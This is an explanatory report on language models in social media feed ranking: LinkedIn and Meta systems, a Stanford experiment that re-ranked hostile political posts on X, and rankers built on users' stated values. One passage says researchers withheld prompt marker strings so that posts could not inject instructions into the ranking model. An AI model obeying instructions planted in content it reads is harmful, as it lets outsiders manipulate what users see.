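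Live tests went less well. Hertel and colleagues describe a ranker of the same general type, without calling it 360Brew. Its prompt described a post and the member's history in words, then ended with a question such as "Will the member click on this post?" LinkedIn trained the model to answer yes or no and used the strength of its "yes" as the probability of a click. The model did well on posts from strangers, but it never beat the existing ranker overall. Words were a poor way to express how close two people are, and the model made poor use of numbers such as a count of likes. The prompts also took a lot of computation, since each post took up hundreds of tokens. The ranker that LinkedIn eventually chose uses just two tokens to represent a past post and the member's response to it.

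LinkedIn's main feed ranker is the behaviour-trained transformer that Hertel and colleagues built, not 360Brew. Some writers have told LinkedIn users that 360Brew now runs the feed, and Lecocq's *Reverse-Engineering LinkedIn's 360Brew From Their Engineering Blog* states that it replaced the ranking system in 2026. Someone who believed this might look for the feed's values in a prompt that the main ranker doesn't have.

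In live tests, the chosen ranker increased time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. Members who visited daily spent 2.38% more time, monthly visitors spent 0.82% more, and new members showed no significant change. The ranker learns from long histories, so it has little data on new members. The text-based retrieval system, by contrast, had helped most with members whose behaviour LinkedIn knew least about.

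### What Meta reported in July 2026

A language model now analyses every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram for features ranging from topic to tone. Meta told investors that it can use the resulting labels to rank and recommend content and to enforce its content rules. It also uses agents based on language models to judge content quality and test ranking changes. Meta is still developing what it calls "LLM-native" recommenders. It further trained a large model on recommendation data and found that results improved steadily with scale, but it described this as a research milestone.

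Meta reported that the time people spent on Instagram worldwide grew by a double-digit percentage between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, mostly because of better recommendations. Time spent on Facebook video rose by 9%. A year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credited better recommendations with increases of 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025).

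These totals don't show how much language models contributed, because a yearly rise also reflects new users and every other change to the app, and Meta did not say what would have happened without the new models. Its most specific figure is far smaller. Meta's largest ever improvement to Reels ranking in a single release increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the yearly totals, since many small gains can add up over a year and sessions are not the same as time. But Meta attributed the gain to faster computation and a model that draws on more of each user's history, so it mainly credited behavioural data.

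More than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed are now less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. Meta says its largest ranking models can now identify high-quality new Reels as soon as people create them. If so, the company has to decide what "high-quality" means before viewers have reacted to them.

### Recommendations as short codes

Companies use the term "generative recommender" for several different designs. PPC Land reports that LinkedIn gave this name to its new ranker, but it only scores posts that other systems have found, typically about 500 at a time. In a fuller version of the idea, the model produces the recommendation itself. Hertel and colleagues cite OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, as one that combines finding and ranking in this way.

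Such systems usually start by giving each item a short code. Software sorts videos into broad groups by the similarity of their embeddings, then divides each group into smaller ones. A sourdough video might get the code 12-7-3, where 12 covers cooking and 7 covers baking. Three positions with 256 possible numbers each allow about 16.8 million codes. A user's history becomes a string of these codes, and a transformer predicts the next code one number at a time, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word.

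The probability of a whole code is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the model gives the numbers in the sourdough video's code, 12-7-3, probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The video then gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. A travel video with the code 40-2-9 might get 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. The travel video is the better recommendation even though its first number was less likely, so these systems follow several partial codes at once. A new baking video can get a code from its content alone, and because it shares its first two numbers with older baking videos, the model can recommend it straight away.

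This design removes many of the steps between a user's history and the feed, and some of the points where people can see a choice being made. Nobody names the groups, so "cooking" is only an observer's guess at what 12 means. Hertel and colleagues mention that Kuaishou's system also uses repeated "preference alignment", which adjusts a model toward outputs people are thought to prefer. If a company infers those preferences from viewing records, the goal is still engagement, but it is now encoded in the model's parameters and no one can read it as a list of weights.

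Meta has begun using language models to choose ads. Its new system predicts the best ad for each person from the ads and the person's preferences together, instead of scoring every possible ad separately. Meta has deployed the first such model in the part of its system that finds candidate ads.

### Whether the goal has changed

| System | Target or yardstick | Result the company reported |
|---|---|---|
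| LinkedIn's text-based retrieval | Whether a member lingers on, reacts to, comments on or reposts a post | 0.2% more members interacting each day |
| LinkedIn's main ranker | Long viewing, likes, comments, shares and other actions | 2.10% more time spent |
| LinkedIn's text-prompt ranker | Yes-or-no predictions of clicks, likes and comments | Never beat the existing ranker in live tests |
| Instagram's new Reels ranker | Judged by sessions, reshares and time spent | 0.15% more sessions |

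All of these targets are forms of engagement. LinkedIn calls the actions in the first row "professional interactions", but other platforms count much the same actions. Meta describes reshares and time spent as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". That assumes people spend time on what they want, but engagement is least reliable as a guide to what they want when the posts are political. Neither of LinkedIn's two full papers on these systems reports asking members whether their feeds had improved.

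Better analysis of content has therefore mostly helped the companies pursue their existing goal. If that goal is flawed, the improvement could make it more harmful. Older systems could identify a post as provocative only after it had collected angry replies, but a model that processes the text can predict those replies within a minute.

Written goals are starting to appear outside the main rankers, however. Jurka told Software Engineering Daily that LinkedIn's product managers write policies that define good content, including how timely it should be. Each policy is a version-controlled text file that works much like a prompt. A language model grades samples of the system's results against the policy, and if the managers disagree with the grades, a coding assistant may revise the wording. LinkedIn has used this process to refine its definition of inauthentic content, such as formulaic AI-written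 replies. Jurka said engineers can now check whether a model trained on behaviour produces a good feed, where before they could only hope it would. The main ranker still relies on engagement, but the policies help LinkedIn notice when engagement and quality diverge, and give it a reason to change the system.

LinkedIn also weights actions differently for each member. For example, Jurka says, a marketer may come to LinkedIn for comments and followers, while someone preparing for a job interview just wants useful advice. This is a more thoughtful use of engagement than a single formula for everyone, but LinkedIn still has to infer what each person came for.

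### The companies' reasons

Both companies say that language models make recommendations more relevant. The live tests support this if relevance means that people react more. The case is strongest for LinkedIn members with few connections, who often had little in their feeds otherwise.

Another reason is simplicity. VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model* says maintenance costs had risen sharply under the old arrangement. The new ranker uses about 80% fewer hand-built inputs than its predecessor, and Hertel and colleagues report that it needs 30% less energy to score each item. But Jurka said the rebuild took a couple of hundred engineers, and that managers and engineers can now change so many parts at once that coordination has become a problem.

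The evidence is weakest for the benefit to new creators. MediaPost's *LinkedIn Uses New AI Models To Rebuild Feed Algorithm* reports that LinkedIn hopes authors will reach a more diverse range of people. But the published tests measured effects on readers, and a fresher feed could still come from the same well-known accounts. LinkedIn's use of popularity in its embeddings and the requirement of an earlier outside reaction both put unknown authors at a disadvantage. A better test would compare how many people saw posts by authors with small followings before and after the change.

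### What an outsider would need

LinkedIn's papers describe design in unusual detail, including what goes into each model, how engineers trained it and which attempts failed, whereas Meta's statement to investors mostly gives results. But neither company has published anything about its current ranking comparable to X's release of the code and signal weights for its For You feed. Hertel and colleagues don't give LinkedIn's signal weights, and even a complete list would be harder to interpret than X's, because LinkedIn's weights differ from member to member.

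LinkedIn's quality policies would be much easier to read, and a dated history of those files would show what the company means by "authentic" and when that meaning changed. To check Meta's labels for tone, outsiders would need the instructions used to produce them, a sample of labelled posts and a record of how each label affects a post's rank, because a model could label two equally angry posts differently depending on which side they took.

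Some of the secrecy has legitimate reasons. Ramanujam and colleagues withheld the exact marker strings in their prompts so that people could not use the strings to insert instructions for the model in their posts. The company could show such details to independent auditors without publishing them.

Fairness between groups is the hardest thing to judge from a description. LinkedIn says its ranking uses professional information and behaviour but not sensitive demographic attributes. Yet the text that went into its 2025 retrieval model included each member's name, location, languages and education history, from which a language model can often guess a person's sex, age or ethnic background. Jurka said LinkedIn audits every feed model it ships, using statistical checks of whether the feed treats different audiences and creators equitably. He didn't say which groups the audits compare or how large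 a gap would stop a release. With those details and the audit results, an outsider could start to judge whether leaving out the demographic fields had worked.

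## An experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down on X

Researchers outside the platforms can rarely test how a feed's ranking affects people, because only the company can change the ranking. In the summer of 2024, a Stanford-led team got around this by rearranging the feeds of American volunteers on X without the company's cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports that volunteers who saw fewer hostile political posts came to feel about two degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about two degrees colder.

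The experiment measured affective polarization, which means hostility toward the opposing party and its supporters. This is different from disagreement about policy, since two people can disagree about taxes and still like each other. Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Piccardi and colleagues used that rating alone, while other researchers subtract it from people's rating of their own side.

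### How the extension changed the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, an earlier version of the paper, set out the method in detail. Participants installed an extension, a small add-on program, in the Chrome or Edge browser. Each time they loaded the For You feed, four things happened:

1. X sent a batch of about 35 posts, and the extension intercepted it before the page could display it.
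2. The extension passed the batch to the researchers' server, where a small language model picked out the political posts.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post.
4. The server treated any post with at least four yeses as hostile, rearranged the feed and sent it back to the browser.

This added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed. Control groups had the same delay but got their original feed back.

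In the reduced-exposure arm, the server multiplied each hostile post's position by its number of yeses and then by ten, and moved the post down that many places. A post in third place with four yeses dropped 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 places. The server deleted nothing, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team was wary of removing posts because of "censorship concerns". But the median participant saw only 94 posts a day, so for many people a drop of 120 places had nearly the same effect as deletion.

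The researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts, so they took hostile posts for the increased-exposure arm from those X had recommended in the past day to other participants with the same political leaning. About once every 30 posts, the server picked one at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts and inserted it at a random position. A Democrat would see more of the hostile material already circulating among Democrats.

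The server moved down 85 posts per person per day on average in the first arm and inserted 11 in the second. Participants would never have scrolled to many of the 85. Exposure to hostile posts, measured by what people saw, fell by 91% in the first arm and rose by 23% in the second.

### What counted as hostile

The eight questions came from Voelkel and colleagues (2024), who had tested 25 ways of reducing antidemocratic attitudes and dislike between parties. The model checked whether a post expressed:

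- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have contact with the other side
- a biased evaluation of politicized facts.

The researchers checked the filter for political posts against 300 posts, each labelled by three people. Of the posts the filter flagged as political, 92% were political according to most of the labellers, and the filter caught about 90% of the political posts. For the eight questions, the researchers relied on an earlier laboratory study by some of the same team, in which a language model's labels matched those of trained annotators about as well as the annotators' labels matched one another.

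The model's good agreement with annotators shows that it applied the definitions much as people would, but not that the definitions were right. Some were broad. The prompt for biased evaluation included posts that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes much ordinary political opinion. Requiring a post to meet four definitions made the test stricter, but dislike, distrust, social distance and biased evaluation tended to occur together, so a post could meet four without supporting violence or anything undemocratic.

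Before the intervention, the criterion flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. X may have shown Republicans more hostile posts, or the model may have judged the two sides' language differently. The percentages alone don't show which. Either way, a platform that adopted this criterion would demote a larger share of the political posts that Republicans see.

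### Who took part

The team recruited participants through two survey companies between 7 July and 14 August 2024, a period that included the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Participants were American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans and used X on a computer. At least 5% of the posts in their feed had to be political, and about 73% of those screened met this requirement. Participants earned $20 for finishing.

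Of 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 completed the study, with 727 in the reduced-exposure arm and 529 in the increased-exposure arm. About two-thirds were Democrats. Within each arm, the researchers randomly assigned people to the altered feed or to a control group. Everyone saw an unaltered feed for three days, then spent seven days in their assigned condition. Dropout rates were similar in the treatment and control groups.

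The researchers preregistered the study, putting their planned outcomes, analyses and sample sizes on record beforehand. This made it harder to pick out flattering results later. They measured the main outcome, warmth toward the other party, through a survey the day after the experiment ended and through occasional questions inside the feed, in coloured boxes that looked roughly like posts.

### What changed

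The table gives the differences from the control groups in the 2024 version, all on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
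| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The published article likewise reports shifts of more than two degrees in both directions, with no detectable difference between the parties. The intervals in the first row come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. The combined evidence is stronger because the two arms moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and the questions in the feed produced similar results.

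The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and neither arm changed how calm or excited people felt. The researchers also found no significant change in seven other political attitudes, including support for partisan violence. Voelkel and colleagues had already found that dislike of the other party doesn't underlie antidemocratic attitudes in general, although it is linked to people's willingness to support undemocratic candidates. A slightly warmer view of the other party is therefore not evidence that people are more committed to democracy.

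### How much is two degrees?

An average shift of two degrees could mean that everyone moved by two degrees, or that one person in ten moved by twenty and the rest didn't move. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of change in American affective polarization. That is smaller than it sounds, because the national trend is only about 0.6 points a year, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization produced an average shift of 5.4 points, mostly through one-off treatments that would be hard to repeat for a whole population.

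So two degrees is a small change for any one person. It would matter mainly if a platform could produce it in millions of people and make it last.

### The cost to the platform

The 2024 version found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. People in the reduced-exposure arm averaged less time on X than the control group, 42.2 minutes a day against 46.8, but the difference could have been due to chance. The published analysis appears less reassuring for platforms. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people in this arm spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

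A drop in time spent on the platform would fit with earlier work. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks and found that people spent less time on those sites and saw fewer adverts. Daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025).

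Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, drew a stronger conclusion in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025). He said the study linked the problematic content with greater engagement, which gives platforms a powerful incentive not to reduce polarization. The 2024 figures support this only in part. Participants liked political posts more often than non-political ones, but they liked hostile political posts less often than other political posts (4.6% against 5.2%). A ranker trained on engagement might therefore promote some hostile posts simply because they are political. Milli and colleagues found that the more hostile selection of tweets on Twitter also left users feeling worse about the other side.

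### Why earlier experiments found nothing

Around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta altered feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Neither switching people to a chronological feed nor showing them less content from like-minded sources had a detectable effect on polarization. A later comparison of X's algorithm with its chronological feed also found no change in affective polarization.

Gayo Avello thinks the new experiment directly challenges the Meta result. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the findings are compatible, which seems the better reading. The Meta studies changed whose posts people saw, or in what order, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw. The Meta changes need not affect hostility, because a newest-first feed can be full of insults and posts from like-minded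 friends can be mild. A language model made the narrower test possible because it could sort posts by content as they arrived.

### What one week on X cannot show

Participants were assigned to feeds at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that the altered feeds caused the change in feeling. How long the change would last is unknown, because the researchers took their last measurement a day after the experiment ended. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might fade or build up over time. Piccardi and colleagues reply that a platform using this ranking would apply it continuously. Even then, people might get used to a milder feed and return to their old feelings.

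The experiment used a browser extension to change the feeds of only a few hundred people, so it couldn't measure how people would change what they post if X demoted hostile posts for everyone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that tests on individuals miss this second effect, because people also learn from ranking what kind of post spreads. Some might write fewer hostile posts, and others might learn to phrase their hostility so that the model didn't detect it.

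All the participants were partisan Americans during a heated campaign, and the method worked only in desktop browsers, so the result may not carry over to calmer periods, other countries or people who use X on a phone. X has also replaced its ranker since the experiment. Allen and Tucker (2025) warn in *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, a commentary published alongside the study, that platform changes can invalidate earlier findings even when a company cooperates. An independent method at least lets researchers repeat the test without the company's permission. Piccardi and colleagues have published their data and analysis code, including scripts that reweight the participants to resemble X's American users.

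### A longer test with other rankers

Stray and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication from September 2024 to February 2025. Their experiment used the same kind of extension on Facebook, Reddit and X, and tested five new rankers with 9,386 participants. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lower if they contained insults or moral outrage. Another added news from credible outlets.

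Across all five rankers, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees from the earlier experiment and suggest that the research may be producing replicable results. The comparison slightly overstates the newer result, because part of the 1.5 degrees came from participants cooling toward their own party rather than warming toward the other.

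On the preregistered index of polarization, the average effect was just 0.027 standard deviations. It was 0.042 for the ranker that pushed down insults and outrage, the one most like the X experiment's. The ranker that only lifted constructive posts had no significant effect, but the two rankers' results were too close to say which worked better. The team's post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that surveys inside the feed found no effect, whereas in the X experiment such surveys gave the clearest results.

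Still, finding an effect after months of treatment makes it less likely that the first result was a brief reaction to an unfamiliar feed. The rankers led people to spend slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the ranker that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

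A separate experiment on Bluesky compared whole feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content and made users worse at perceiving social norms. A newest-first feed and a feed designed to limit extreme content showed people less contentious material.

### The same tool in other hands

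The extension lets users and researchers change a feed without the platform's agreement. The code is public, and Stanford University (2025) says others can use it to build their own ranking systems. The team is also studying rankings meant to improve mental health, and the same approach can rank posts by the values people say they hold. A person who wanted less political hostility could install the extension and remove it at any time.

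In the increased-exposure arm, the same software made people colder toward their fellow citizens by inserting about eleven posts a day. Participants had agreed to let the researchers alter their feeds, but they didn't know in which direction, and few could tell. About 74% said the extension hadn't affected their experience on X, and the figure was nearly the same in the altered-feed and control groups. When Piccardi and colleagues trained a program to guess from people's comments whether their feed had changed, it did no better than chance.

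Eight short questions and a rule for counting the answers defined the criterion. Someone who controlled such an extension could reword the questions in minutes to cover hostility toward only one party. The experiment didn't test a one-sided criterion, so the effect of one is unknown.

A platform could move posts up or down in the same way for all its users without anyone installing an extension. This would be harder to detect, because people using X's own app see only the final order, whereas whoever runs an extension can compare the feed X sent with the feed the participant saw.

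## Feeds ranked by the values people say they hold

Researchers decided what counted as hostile in the experiment on hostile posts. Some of them have also tried ranking feeds by values that users choose, such as caring or tradition, and have measured how far X's ordinary ranking departs from those values.

### Nineteen values and what X promoted

Both projects use a list of values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that guide people across many situations. The current version has 19, arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and tolerance, reflect similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and power, tend to conflict.

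*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users, recruited in September and October 2024 and balanced by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered questions about their values and installed an extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. The researchers looked at which posts X had promoted into For You from accounts the participants followed. This leaves out posts from accounts they didn't follow, but it separates the effect of X's ranking from people's choices about whom to follow. A language model rated the values in each post.

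| Group | Values | Effect of X's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility | Promoted (0.133) |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, novelty, pleasure | Promoted (0.034) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Demoted (−0.036) |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, nature, tolerance | Demoted (−0.054) |

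The numbers are regression coefficients, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their absolute values. "Conservation" here means preserving order and custom, not protecting nature, which belongs to another group of values.

The researchers compared these results with what people said they valued, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau. People's stated values matched the posts of the accounts they followed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302, but had a weak negative correlation (−0.150) with the values X's ranking promoted.

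The figure was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, it was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). Members of both parties overestimated how closely the ranking matched their values.

The average could be negative even if X had not learned what each user disliked, because a ranking that demoted posts about caring for everybody would score badly with anyone who values caring highly. The party gap could arise the same way if Republicans, on average, give more importance to tradition and security.

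### Why replies may be the cause

Epstein and colleagues suspect the gap comes from arguments. They recorded what participants did on X in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected, and compared the values in those posts with the participants' own.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted what suited their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X's 2023 code gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, and its August 2026 weights give it 10 times the weight. A Democrat who argues with a post could therefore cause X to show them more posts like it, which would lead to more arguments.

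This explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. The evidence about replies is also thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. Stanford HAI reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which goes further than the paper. Most engagement was likes and reposts, which matched people's values.

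### Turning values into a score

The remedy that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose has the same form as X's own formula, with ratings of a post's content in place of predicted reactions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads a post's text, images and link descriptions and rates each of the 19 values from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The score is the weighted sum:

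score = (weight of caring × rating for caring) + (weight of achievement × rating for achievement) + …

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and everything else to 0. In Post A, a nurse thanks the colleagues who covered her shifts, and the model rates it 5 for caring and 1 for achievement. In Post B, a founder celebrates a big sale and thanks the team, and the model rates it 2 for caring and 6 for achievement.

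- Post A: (1 × 5) + (0.5 × 1) = 5.5
- Post B: (1 × 2) + (0.5 × 6) = 5

Post A comes first. If the user raises achievement one notch to 0.75, Post A scores 5.75 and Post B scores 6.5, so Post B moves ahead. If the user is tired of success stories and sets achievement to −0.5, Post A scores 4.5 and Post B scores −1. Tied posts stay in the order X gave them.

A single rating can also change the order in this example. If the model had given Post A a 4 for caring instead of a 5, Post B would have ranked higher at the original settings. The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings of about 4,500 posts. The model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points per value, while one person's rating differed from the average of the others by 1.07 points. So the model is about as good as a person at this task, but neither is precise enough to rank posts reliably when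 their scores are close.

### Can people recognise their own values in a feed?

In March 2025, 141 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's For You feed on X and ranked them by one value that the person had rated highly. Participants saw the top 20 beside the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and had to say which feed contained more of that value. They did this four times, with a different value each time.

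Participants were right in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. About 37% got all four right, compared with roughly 6% by guessing. They recognised caring 89.7% of the time but respect, which Schwartz defines as avoiding upsetting or harming others, only 47.1% of the time, although the figure for respect comes from only 17 trials.

The second study, in July 2025, gave 250 people sliders for the values. Some could move only one, others up to five, and one group could move all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed ranked by their own settings. People who had changed one value succeeded in 72.6% of trials and those who had changed several in 61.5%, for an overall rate of 63.4%. Among people who had changed several values, the number they changed made little difference.

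These rates show that people can notice the method's effect, at least with one value, but not that they would prefer the resulting feed, because each study lasted a single session and neither tested whether anyone would keep using it.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared X's order with the orders produced by people who had all 19 sliders. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.06, so the two were practically unrelated, and the researchers conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion seems too strong, because X had already picked those posts out of thousands and its ranking may have served people's values at that stage. Almost any new rule that ignored engagement might also have reshuffled the posts as thoroughly.

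### A library of 78 values

Nineteen values may be too few for some people. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for X that offers 78. The researchers started with 145 values from six published lists, including three classic psychology lists and lists made for Reddit, the Chinese network Weibo and recommender systems. They dropped any value that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually appeared together.

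The scoring rule is the same weighted sum, but a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each value as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The extension collects about 70 posts and takes five to ten seconds to reorder them, which is slow for a commercial feed but tolerable for volunteers.

Kolluri and colleagues checked the model's ratings for only 12 of the 78 values, having five people rate about 30 posts for each. The model's ratings matched the average person's 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present, ranging from 68.8% for restraint to 100% for basic bodily needs. On the three-point scale, the model's average error was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for a single person.

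In interviews, twelve people tried the extension with one of the six lists and then with the full library, and ten preferred the library. In an experiment with 257 people, 44 got the library and the rest got one list each. People with the library used some broad values less. The average weight on equality, for example, was 0.50 among people given only the list that contained it and 0.07 among those with the library. The researchers suggest that the library group switched to more specific values, such as compassion or broad-mindedness.

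Kolluri and colleagues had three language models, rather than people, pick out each person's feed, and the models chose correctly 71.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the human tests, since one language model may read posts much as another does. People using the library set about half of the 78 values. People in the slider study found feeds harder to recognise once they had changed more than one value, so few library users could probably tell what all those settings had done.

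### Asking about posts instead of values

A more direct way to use stated preferences is to ask people about the posts themselves. For each tweet in their 2023 study of Twitter, Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see others like it. They scored yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, then assembled a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. Users never scrolled through this feed, so the researchers worked out its effects from the answers users had already given about each tweet.

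Besides reducing anger and partisanship, this feed had less sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's own selection, both in the tweets and in the emotions readers reported. But it removed the other side's tweets without removing the hostility toward that side. Twitter's ranking made users feel worse about their opponents than a newest-first feed did, by 0.17 standard deviations, and this feed did not significantly improve on that.

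Milli and colleagues found a partial fix. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the first version broke ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility toward the other side fell a great deal and users no longer saw extra tweets from their own side. This added a goal that users had not asked for, but it only affected choices between tweets that a user had rated equally.

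### Expressing a value and attacking it

A post about tradition can support it or attack it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues told GPT-4o to count a value only when the post supports it, so a post that mocks tradition gets a 0, the same as a post unrelated to tradition. As a result, someone who asks for more tradition isn't sent more mockery of it, but also has no slider for seeing less of that mockery.

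The model also has to infer whether a post's author approves of what the post describes. The researchers' prompt includes a post by someone filming in a war zone, who reports that people carrying white flags have been shot. They rated it 6 for caring, presumably because the author condemns the cruelty. Models sometimes get this wrong. One post in the study reported that Donald Trump had refused to go on stage until a journalists' association met his demands. GPT-4o rated it 3 for power, though the post reads more like a report, or even a criticism, than an endorsement.

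*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) uses one model to detect whether a text concerns a value and another to classify whether the text supports or violates it. On Reddit, this revealed strong opposition to conformity in communities such as r/Vegan and r/AbolishTheMonarchy. A ranker could use the second model's output to give attacks on a value a negative rating, which would make the traditionalist's slider work.

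Readers also disagree with one another about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans to rate the values expressed in posts and showed them 5,211 posts from X. One post said that not every disability is visible. All its raters thought it expressed concern for equality and none thought it expressed tradition, but they were split on whether it expressed humility.

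The average correlation between two people's ratings of a post was 0.201, partly because most ratings are 0, so changing one value by a single point can reshuffle the whole ranking. Without further training, GPT-4o's ratings correlated less closely with a person's, at 0.165. Training it on 600 posts that people had largely agreed about raised this to 0.294. Adding each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334, so the personalised model matched a person's judgment better than another person typically did.

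However, for 8 of the 19 values, people who held a value strongly were more likely to see it in posts, so a model personalised for someone who prizes achievement may label more of that person's feed as expressing achievement. The 2026 study of X used personalised labels, so some of the match it found between people's values and the accounts they followed could come from the labelling. This less easily explains the negative figure for X's ranking.

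### Values people hold and posts they want

People can value something without wanting to read about it on X. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 13 people to think aloud as they set the sliders. One cared about nature but turned its slider down, expecting people on X to "amplify the worst part of it". Another turned up achievement just to get more posts about AI. In the main study, the correlation between people's slider settings and their questionnaire answers averaged 0.39, so the two were related but far from interchangeable.

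The finding about X rests on what people said they valued, not on whether they wanted the posts. Milli and colleagues asked users about the posts themselves, and found that users very slightly preferred Twitter's selection to the newest tweets. The two results come from different years and samples, but they can both be true, because a user might rank caring first in a questionnaire and still open X mainly for jokes and football.

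People may also describe who they would like to be. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on their ideal ones. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off after the ones based on ideal preferences, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. So an answer about ideals can be useful to a ranker, even if following it makes the feed less fun. The result is also mildly encouraging for platforms, which need people to come back.

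Sliders help with this problem because they let people choose what they want to see and change their minds once they see the result. Participants in the large *Alexandria* experiment re-ranked their feeds about seven times in ten minutes.

### Weights that pull against each other

Users can turn up values that conflict in Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and independent thought. The formula adds the two, so a post praising an old custom and a post praising someone who broke with it may both rise. Neither the score nor the interface shows the user the conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their interface hid such conflicts, and suggest showing people examples of what a setting would do.

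A sum also can't represent conditions. For example, a user might want posts about security only when they also show compassion, which no set of 19 weights can represent. The researchers propose letting users combine values with "and" and "or", or make requests in plain language.

Adding up values also favours posts that express many of them. In the slider study, re-ranking strengthened all the values in the feed, even though some people had turned values down. A user who sets most sliders above zero will mainly get more earnest posts, whichever values they chose.

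### Whose list is it?

Any list of values will leave some out. In the *Alexandria* experiment, people who had only one of the six lists named 84 missing values, and the full library covered 55 of them. The values it lacked included great wealth and queerness. The library also has an entry called "Spam, Reposts, Bots", which few people would call a value, though many turned it down.

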